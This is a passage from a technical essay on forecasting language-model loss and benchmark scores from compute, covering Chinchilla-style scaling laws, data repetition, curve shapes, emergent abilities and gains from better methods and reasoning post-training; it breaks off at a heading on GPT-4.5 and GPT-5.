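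V4-Flash is a mixture of experts, so it is unclear which parameter count to use for N. DeepMind fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, the parameters that are inactive for one token still store things the model has learned and can use for other tokens. The predicted loss is therefore probably too high if N is the active count and too low if N is the total.

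For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the replicated formula gives a loss of 1.95 using the 37 billion active parameters and 1.89 using all 671 billion. That difference of 0.06 is more than twice the gap the same formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues modeled loss using both model size and the number of experts, and found that adding experts helped less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the study used the same number of tokens for every model, so it may have understated the benefit. A forecaster without a law for the design can compute one loss from total parameters and another from active parameters, and treat them as the ends of a range. Comparing a new mixture of experts with an older one of similar sparsity is safer, since much of the error should cancel.

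### When new text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that nearly all training text is new to the model. Chinchilla's training run made slightly more than one pass through some of its web text and 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, but less than one through most of the rest. Developers may find it harder to keep repetition this low, since compute is growing faster than the supply of good text.

Repeating training data a few times doesn't change a loss forecast much. The 13 trillion tokens in the GPT-4 leak, for example, include two passes through the text and four through the code. If repeated tokens reduce loss as much as new ones, the replicated formula gives a data penalty of 0.033 nats. If they don't reduce it at all, the penalty is 0.043 to 0.055, depending on how much of the data was code. The true value is probably between these, so repetition adds at most about 0.02 nats.

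With many repeats, a model can start to memorize its training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, explain how later laws deal with this. A 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues made repeated text worth less than new text, but more passes always helped. A 2026 law by Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for memorization:

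loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes over them. With a single pass, the last term is zero, which leaves the Chinchilla formula. This penalty term grows with more passes or a larger model and shrinks with more distinct text.

Baron and colleagues found that under earlier recipes based on such laws, the best achievable loss with 100 million distinct tokens fell to 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose as compute increased. They attribute this partly to using the same training settings at every scale. The most important setting was weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero and so discourages memorization. Larger models and more passes over the data need more weight decay.

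The team also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling, and added a term to the law for its benefit. With both changes, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰. Their best weight-decay settings still worked well on a run with 16 times the compute of the runs used to choose them.

The same group then extended its law much further in a November post, *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026). For a fixed dataset of 5 trillion tokens, DeepMind's advice of 20 tokens per parameter would mean stopping at 250 billion parameters, however much compute was available. Under the new law, the best size keeps growing with compute. At 10²⁹ FLOP it is roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters across all the models in the ensemble, about 7,000 times DeepMind's figure.

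The experiments behind this recommendation used at most 400 million distinct tokens and models of at most 398 million parameters. The post therefore extends the law to 12,500 times as much data. It also assumes a billion times the compute of the 10²⁰ FLOP result, and 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A check at 16 times the compute gives little support for so large an extrapolation, and errors at small scale misled developers after 2020.

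The post is therefore poor evidence about the size of any model due soon. But it gives forecasters a reason to distrust the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter when a developer is short of new text, because the developer may then use extra compute to train larger models and make repeated passes over the same text. If developers adopt ensembling, an announced parameter count could be the size of one model or the total for several.

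### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

A developer can avoid most of these problems by fitting a law to its own small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions of this kind. For the first, OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

loss = a × C^b + c

where C is compute, c is the unavoidable loss and b is negative. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

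The second prediction was about HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate). The pass rate is the share of successful attempts at a problem. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure a pass rate. It then sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training.

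The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. None of these predictions was for the headline HumanEval score of 67.0%. OpenAI also chose which group to show and released the predictions only with the results, so readers have to trust the company on much of this. OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, its earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

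If the leaked estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest model behind the loss prediction used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. Many outside groups could afford a run of that size, but they couldn't have repeated the prediction because they lacked OpenAI's training data, its methods and the private code it used as a test. They also didn't know GPT-4's compute, which is still not shown in the report's charts, which are scaled so that it equals 1. An outsider has to use a scaling law fitted to other models and guess its inputs, as one forecaster did for GPT-4.

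## Predicting benchmark scores from loss or compute

The replicated Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Forecasters have to choose a shape for the curve whether they predict scores from loss or directly from compute, and the choice matters more the further they extend the curve.

### Three shapes for the curve

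Before fitting anything, forecasters usually rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result as 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

If MMLU scores are rescaled so that chance (25%) is 0 and the ceiling (100%) is 1, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 0.25 and Chinchilla's 67.6% becomes 0.57. The true ceiling is often a little below 100% because many benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions.

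The simplest curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, C:

rescaled score = a + b × log C

A straight-line fit of benchmark score against the logarithm of compute assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, however good the model already is. A forecast for GPT-4 made a month before its release used such a line for MMLU. Straight lines work tolerably in the middle of the score range, but they eventually predict scores above 100%.

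An S-curve, or logistic curve, avoids this by flattening at both ends:

rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

If accuracy follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The curve's symmetry also implies that models approach the ceiling at the same rate as they rose from chance level, which there is no strong reason to expect.

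Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a third shape, in which the logarithm of the score follows a power law:

−log(rescaled score) = A / C^α

This also gives an S-shape, but one that approaches the ceiling more slowly. Suppose a developer's earlier models had rescaled scores of 20% at 10²³ FLOP and 50% at 10²⁴. All three curves can pass through both points exactly, and they then continue like this:

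| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | S-curve | Power law in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| 10²⁶ | 110% | 94% | 88% |

For the next tenfold increase, the choice of curve changes the forecast by only 6 points. After another tenfold increase, the line predicts a score above the maximum, and one of the other two curves leaves the model twice as far from a perfect score as the other does.

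Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested their law on models they had trained, with up to 17 billion parameters. For each of twelve benchmarks, they fitted the curve to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so neither shape was clearly better.

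They also fitted a version that separates parameters, N, from training tokens, D:

−log(rescaled score) = A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula without the term for unavoidable loss, since the team assumed a large enough model could get every question right. It predicted held-out runs, including models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, with an average error of 1.8 points.

Krajewski and colleagues worked under favorable conditions that few forecasters will have. They used the same design and training data for the small and large models, and extended the curves by less than one order of magnitude. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy.

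### Going through the loss

The alternative is to predict the loss first and the score from the loss. Gadre and colleagues, whose law for models with long training also covers loss, found that the average error rate over a group of benchmarks fell exponentially as loss fell:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The constant ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error rate falls as loss falls. The team used this formula to predict a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within 1 point, from runs with a twentieth of its compute. Predicting loss had required runs with only a three-hundredth of the larger model's compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict than the average. The team had also chosen the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because small models scored at least 10 points above chance on them, which excluded the tasks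 most likely to produce surprises.

For multiple-choice tests, developers often replace the general loss with a task loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. The forecast then has two steps:

task loss = A / C^α

score = chance + (ceiling − chance) / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − m)))

The constant m is the task loss at which the model's score is halfway between chance and ceiling. The method assumes that compute affects the score only through the task loss. The task loss can improve steadily while the score is still at chance, so even very small models provide useful data. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), one group fitted both steps on a series of small models using roughly 1% of the target model's compute.

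Meta used a two-step forecast to predict how its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions. It reported that the model did slightly better than predicted. Meta fitted the first step to its own small models, so this was a forecast from inside the company, like OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4.

Krajewski and colleagues argue against the two-step method because errors in the first step carry over into the second. On their own models, predicting scores directly from compute worked better. The problem is likely to be worse for outsiders. Using Gopher and Chinchilla as a crude guide, a difference of 0.01 nats in loss corresponds to about 3 points on MMLU. The loss predicted for DeepSeek-V3 changes by 0.06 nats depending on whether the formula uses total or active parameters. At that rate, this choice alone would move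 the predicted score by well over 10 points. The direct method avoids this problem, but it needs earlier models of a similar design.

Loss may also be a poor intermediate step for predicting benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2023 study in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work that found loss closely tracked capability across model sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A developer can keep its data the same for a series of test models, but an outsider usually can't tell whether the data changed between two releases, and developers have good reason to improve it.

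### Finnveden's extrapolations, 2020 to 2023

Lukas Finnveden, an AI forecasting researcher, tried this for GPT-3 and then checked his curves against larger models as they came out. In late 2020, he took the published scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions and grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores in each category to run from random guessing to his estimate of the best possible performance. Where OpenAI had given a human score, he generally put the maximum about 5% above it.

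Finnveden plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens. That was far more than the small models needed under the scaling laws of the time, so those models were unusually good for their size. A curve fitted to size would have underestimated how much performance improves when a developer scales up efficiently. He fitted both lines and S-curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss, then used Kaplan and colleagues' laws to calculate the parameters, data and compute each loss would require.

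Most categories improved at similar rates. He estimated that near-perfect performance on these benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. He thought better methods might reduce the compute needed by about one order of magnitude.

The first check came in 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Google didn't report a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from those two figures in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. PaLM's average score was right on the curves he had fitted to GPT-3. It scored above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but below trend on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. He warned that the average depended on an arbitrary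 weighting of the categories. Google claimed to have improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3, so matching the old trend was arguably slightly disappointing.

By 2023 the Chinchilla formula had replaced Kaplan and colleagues' laws, so Finnveden converted his horizontal axis to it. This alone made the curves predict faster progress, before he had added any new scores. He then added GPT-4, placing it at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks he had been using:

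| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | grade-school science | above |
| HellaSwag | common sense about everyday events | as expected |
| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | below |
| DROP | reading comprehension with arithmetic | below |

GPT-4's average score was on trend again. Finnveden considered this perhaps slightly below trend, because he would have expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to raise the score above a curve based on compute.

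The series supports the general approach, but less strongly than two averages that landed on the trend might suggest, because misses in opposite directions cancelled out. Someone who had used the same curves to forecast only DROP would have been too optimistic. Finnveden also made the comparison after GPT-4's release, using a compute estimate that no outsider had beforehand. Scores are also only a rough check on compute. For PaLM 2, also released in 2023, he considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plausible, and the model's results fitted both ends of that range about equally well.

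One reader concluded from the chart with GPT-4's four benchmarks that reaching 95% performance would take less than two orders of magnitude more compute. Finnveden preferred the curves based on more than twenty benchmarks, which put 90% about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. On an S-curve, the last few percentage points before the ceiling can require more compute than many of the points before them.

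### Inferring a general ability from many models

Curves like Finnveden's put models from different developers on one axis, as if they all got the same benefit from a unit of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead assume that all language models share a few underlying abilities and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

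To find the abilities, they collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

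The law has two parts. Within a family f, each ability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The score on any other benchmark is then an S-curve in the abilities, with the same constants for every family:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …))

The family constants vary widely. A tenfold increase in compute raised general ability on Ruan and colleagues' scale by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models, but by only 0.13 for OPT, an earlier Meta family. A forecaster who had predicted Llama 2 from OPT's trend would have expected only a quarter of the actual improvement per tenfold increase.

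The lines can also be used to convert training compute between model families. They measure compute in powers of ten above 10²¹ FLOP, so a Falcon model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a general ability of 0.29 × 3 − 0.44 = 0.43. Llama 2 reaches 0.43 at about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On general ability alone, Falcon needed about two and a half times as much compute as Llama 2 for the same result.

For an unreleased model, the method is most useful when the developer has released several models of the same family with known compute. Many families have only three to five sizes, so a good linear fit isn't very strong evidence, and a new generation can have different constants. For closed models without published compute, a forecaster can't estimate the constants.

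A forecaster can still use the second formula if a developer has published scores on common benchmarks but not on the one of interest. Ruan and colleagues report predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The prediction used GPT-4's own results on simpler tests rather than its scale.

### What the best models achieve with a given budget

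Two models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores after post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high scores go for a given amount of compute, rather than the average score. They used results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, and tested about 2,000 of these themselves.

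Their curve marks the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute don't exceed:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

The fit penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, which pushes the curve toward the top of the data. Zhang and colleagues chose a high quantile instead of the maximum because a single odd result can determine a maximum. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give these scores:

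| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | a mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning, multiple choice | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest competition problems in a math benchmark | 53.9% |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% |

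To test whether the curves hold for newer models, the team divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested it on the next period's models. If a curve still holds, 98% of the newer models should score on or below it. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MUSR and GPQA, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the curve, at least in the earliest comparison.

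The 2-point margin is less impressive than it looks because the share can't exceed 100%, so even a curve drawn far too high would miss by at most 2 points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the fitting penalty, which rises when a curve is too high. On newer models, the penalty was about 21% lower for the S-curve than for the flat line, so compute clearly helps predict scores, but moderately. The researchers tested newer models only at amounts of compute that the older ones had covered, so the results don't show how well the curve extends to larger amounts.

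Attainable scores rose fastest in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Such a model would reach 10²⁴ FLOP with about 13 trillion training tokens, which is no longer unusual, so the 53.9% in the table is probably far too low for a new model. That figure presumably comes from a curve that combines older and newer models. A forecaster should check when the models behind such a curve came out and, for mathematics, give more weight to the newest.

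These figures also aren't forecasts for a named model, because the curve is constructed so that nearly all the models in the data score at or below it. A strong developer's model might score close to the curve, while another developer's model trained with the same compute could score 20 points lower. One reasonable approach is to measure how far the developer's previous models fell below the curve for their time and assume a similar gap for the next one.

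### When the model has to write the answer

Many important benchmarks ask a model to write a solution instead of choosing one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, back-tested forecasts for this kind of task. They used Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its developers saved and published many versions from each training run. The score was the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which they modeled as

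−log(pass rate) = E₀ + A / C^α

with different constants for each k. This is the form OpenAI used for GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, plus a constant, E₀, for the part that more compute never removes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to predict the performance of the largest Pythia model, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, on 128 problems from GSM8K. They fitted the formula only to models trained with less compute, and gradually raised the limit on that compute. The predictions became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's compute, or about one and a half when each model had 10,000 attempts per problem. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

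Within that range, the error settled at about 10% of −log(pass rate), whether the model had one attempt or a hundred. An error of that size puts the forecast between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate is 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.7% if it is 5%. The second forecast is off by less than two percentage points, but that can be about a third of the true rate.

Using parameters and tokens separately fitted the models trained with less compute more closely but hardly improved the prediction for the largest model. The team also tried predicting pass rates from the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants in that formula stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. Calculating that probability requires access to the model, so an outsider couldn't use this method for an unreleased model.

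The fitted constants also show how much a curve depends on the model family used to fit it. For a single attempt, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would take a model like Pythia above e⁻², or about 14%, on GSM8K. The models that Krajewski and colleagues held out of their fit used about as much compute as the largest Pythia model, but the reported errors imply that they scored around 58%. A tenth of these models' training data came from a collection of worked mathematics problems. The two teams ran the test differently, which may explain some of the gap, but a forecaster who took Pythia's 14% as a limit for all models would have greatly underestimated these scores.

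Another approach is to ask a language model for the forecast. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of benchmarks, without their names or any results, and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. GPT-5's average error on scores from 2025 papers was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. Seven doctoral students in the field did worse than GPT-5 on a small sample, with an average error of 19.6 points.

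In that experiment, the model was familiar to the forecaster and the benchmark was new, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The approach could still help when a benchmark has no past scores to fit a curve to. GPT-5 was better at ranking parts of the same benchmark by difficulty than at predicting exact scores, so the safest use may be to judge whether a new test is harder or easier than one with known results.

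### Irregular scaling and sudden gains

All of these curves assume that scores change smoothly with scale, but they may not, partly because of how multiple-choice tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), also by Schaeffer and others, argues that a forecaster has to predict how much probability the model will assign to the wrong answers as well as the right one.

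Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if the other three answers have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 45%. The task loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. A larger model might raise that probability from 30% to 40% and still get the question wrong if the probability of one wrong answer also rose, to 45%. The paper suggests that scaling laws for the wrong answers may be possible, but finding them requires the probabilities from a series of related models.

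On a benchmark with thousands of questions, much of this should average out. Krajewski and colleagues included several multiple-choice benchmarks in their test, and their direct law predicted the score on each to within 3 points. But averaging can't help if larger models move toward the same kind of mistake on many questions.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on pretraining loss and benchmark performance and found that a linear law fit closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. On other tasks, performance jumped suddenly or got worse with scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds a U-shaped pattern, in which scores fall before they rise, much as those of OpenAI's models did on one reasoning test.

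The 39% applies to linear laws, and a task that doesn't follow a line may still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores without assuming a formula. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. But it needs scores and losses from earlier in the same training run, which usually only the developer has.

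Lourie and colleagues' result is compatible with Krajewski and colleagues' small errors. A developer that keeps its methods fixed and extends a curve by a factor of seven can often predict scores well. Outsiders are closer to the situation Lourie and colleagues describe, because they compare models with different data and methods and don't know which differences matter. They can at least check whether a benchmark has scaled smoothly over several past generations before relying on a curve for the next.

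Benchmark scores are hardest to predict when they rise suddenly with scale. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score near zero or chance on a task and larger ones do much better. In Finnveden's 2020 charts, scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed flat across the smaller versions of GPT-3 and then rose steeply. Someone who had seen only the smaller models' scores would have had little reason to predict the rise.

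A 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many such jumps to the scoring rule. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a model earns credit only when all ten are right, steady progress on each step looks like a jump in the score:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A forecaster who can measure accuracy on each step will see improvement long before it appears in the score. Allowing many attempts at each problem also reveals improvement earlier. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

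Some jumps may be real changes in ability. Krajewski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues that attributes breaks in the trend to loss thresholds, below which performance starts to improve. One of Finnveden's readers suggested that arithmetic jumps because GPT-3's tokenizer splits numbers into irregular pieces, and arithmetic becomes much easier once a model has learned which digits each piece stands for. If this is right, splitting numbers into single digits should make the curve smoother.

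Ruan and colleagues argue that many apparent jumps come from having too few models. A family with four sizes may have one model before the rise and the next one after it. When they placed many families on a common scale of ability, scores on several supposedly emergent tasks followed a smooth S-curve, and they report predicting the later part of the curve from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A smooth curve can still be very steep. If every released model scores zero, a forecaster who is sure the curve is smooth still can't tell whether the rise will begin with the next model or three generations later. The forecast should then give some probability to a score near zero and some to a high one, rather than predict a single score in between.

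### Carrying the uncertainty in compute through the curve

Even with a well-behaved benchmark, uncertainty about compute can affect the forecast more than the choice of curve. The earlier assumptions for a Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters gave a compute range that extends by a factor of 5.8 on either side of its midpoint. If that midpoint were 10²⁵ FLOP, the S-curve in the first table would predict a score of 80% there, 58% at the lower end of the range and 92% at the upper end. Choosing the power law instead of the S-curve changed the central forecast by only 6 points.

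The same uncertainty about compute has less effect when scores are near the ceiling. If the midpoint of the compute estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the S-curve gives a score of 94%, with a range of 85% to 98%. A forecaster who knows little about a new model's compute can therefore still predict its score fairly accurately on a benchmark that models have almost solved, but that score does little to distinguish strong models from each other.

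## Gains that size and compute figures leave out

A curve of score against compute predicts how well a new model would do if its developer had changed only the amount of compute. Developers also improve their pretraining methods, extend post-training, and let models compute for longer before answering, usually inside software that supplies tools and memory. Forecasters account for these gains by either multiplying the training compute figure they enter into the curve or adding points to the predicted score.

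### Better pretraining methods

Comparing old and new models trained with the same compute is one way to measure the gain from better methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, estimates from such comparisons that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. At a factor of 3, a developer needs a third of last year's compute to match last year's model.

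For an estimate from a much larger sample, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a generation share data and methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

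The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4 a year. The Llama 3.1 models give a lower k, which attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to methods, and the factor rises to 20. Each generation supplied only four models, and Ho and colleagues couldn't say why Llama 3.1 was different. Their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

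Other approaches do little to narrow this range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score, divides out cheaper hardware, and arrives at about 3× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. Its headline figure is a weighted average, and Epoch AI lists the median as 16×. This method measures how quickly followers catch up, and followers can save a lot of compute by training on the outputs of a leader's larger model. That wouldn't help the leader go further, so 60× is probably too high for forecasting a leading model.

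In his 2026 review, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho also led the *Rosetta Stone* study, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

To see what these factors imply, take the illustrative S-curve from the previous section, on which a model scores 50% with 10²⁴ FLOP and 80% with 10²⁵. Suppose a developer's last model scored 50%, and 18 months later it trains a successor with exactly the same compute:

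| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over 18 months | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 65% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 73% |
| 6 | 15 | 83% |
| 10 | 32 | 89% |
| 50 | 354 | 97% |

Choosing 10 instead of 3 multiplies the effective compute by 6 and adds 16 points. The error is about as large as if the compute for a Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters were at the edge of its range instead of the middle.

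Multiplying a forecast by a yearly factor for better methods only makes sense if the curve behind it was fitted to models of about the same age. If the curve was fitted to the leading models of several years, the models with the most compute are usually also the newest, so the curve's slope already includes some of the gain from methods, and the yearly factor counts that part twice.

A single yearly factor may also be the wrong way to measure efficiency gains, because their size may depend on the amount of compute used. An earlier study estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that they explained less than a factor of 10. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as compute grows: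 the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the adoption of DeepMind's advice to train on more data. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's measured advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If that pattern holds, methods should improve more slowly in years when compute barely grows, and small models should benefit less than large ones. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10²³. Capabilities also kept rising in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and according to the 2026 review, better data explains this more easily.

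Multiplying the gains from separate improvements listed in an announcement can overstate their combined effect. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the combined changes made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

The gain from data selection can depend heavily on the test used to measure it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports results from more than 500 models and a method that selects web documents resembling benchmark questions. On ten standard benchmarks, models trained on the selected documents matched a strong existing method with less than half the compute, and matched models trained on unfiltered data with about a fifth. But they were weaker on a broader range of tasks. A compute multiplier measured on popular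 benchmarks could therefore be too high for a new or obscure one.

### Post-training

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts the improvement into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fits an S-curve to the scores of earlier GPT models, finds the compute at which that curve reaches o1's score, and divides by the compute of GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built o1 from. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the improvement was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Estimates from other models and two math benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

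These figures combine the effects of a reasoning model's extra training and the much longer output it writes before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough separation because users can switch its extended thinking off. Epoch AI found that training and thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean roughly threefold from each. Thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, which suggests that 10 to 20 times the inference compute was worth about three times the training compute. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

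The gain also varies by benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier was four times as high on a mock math competition as on GPQA. Reasoning brought no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Scores rose little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that creative writing is harder to grade and train on than math, and that scores on the photograph test may be limited partly by how well models interpret images. To forecast a score on a particular benchmark, it seems safer to use the number of points that the developer's last reasoning model gained over its base model on that benchmark, if both scores are public, than a general factor of 10.

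Adding reasoning to a model that had none is also a one-time gain. If the predecessor was already a reasoning model, its score includes that gain, and the forecaster should add something only for further post-training. The forecaster also shouldn't apply the factor of 10 for reasoning on top of the 2026 review's factor of 10 a year, because the review's estimate already covers post-training.

Past trends give little warning of such a change. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's best models. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of their measure, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the leading score on this index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that.

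### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

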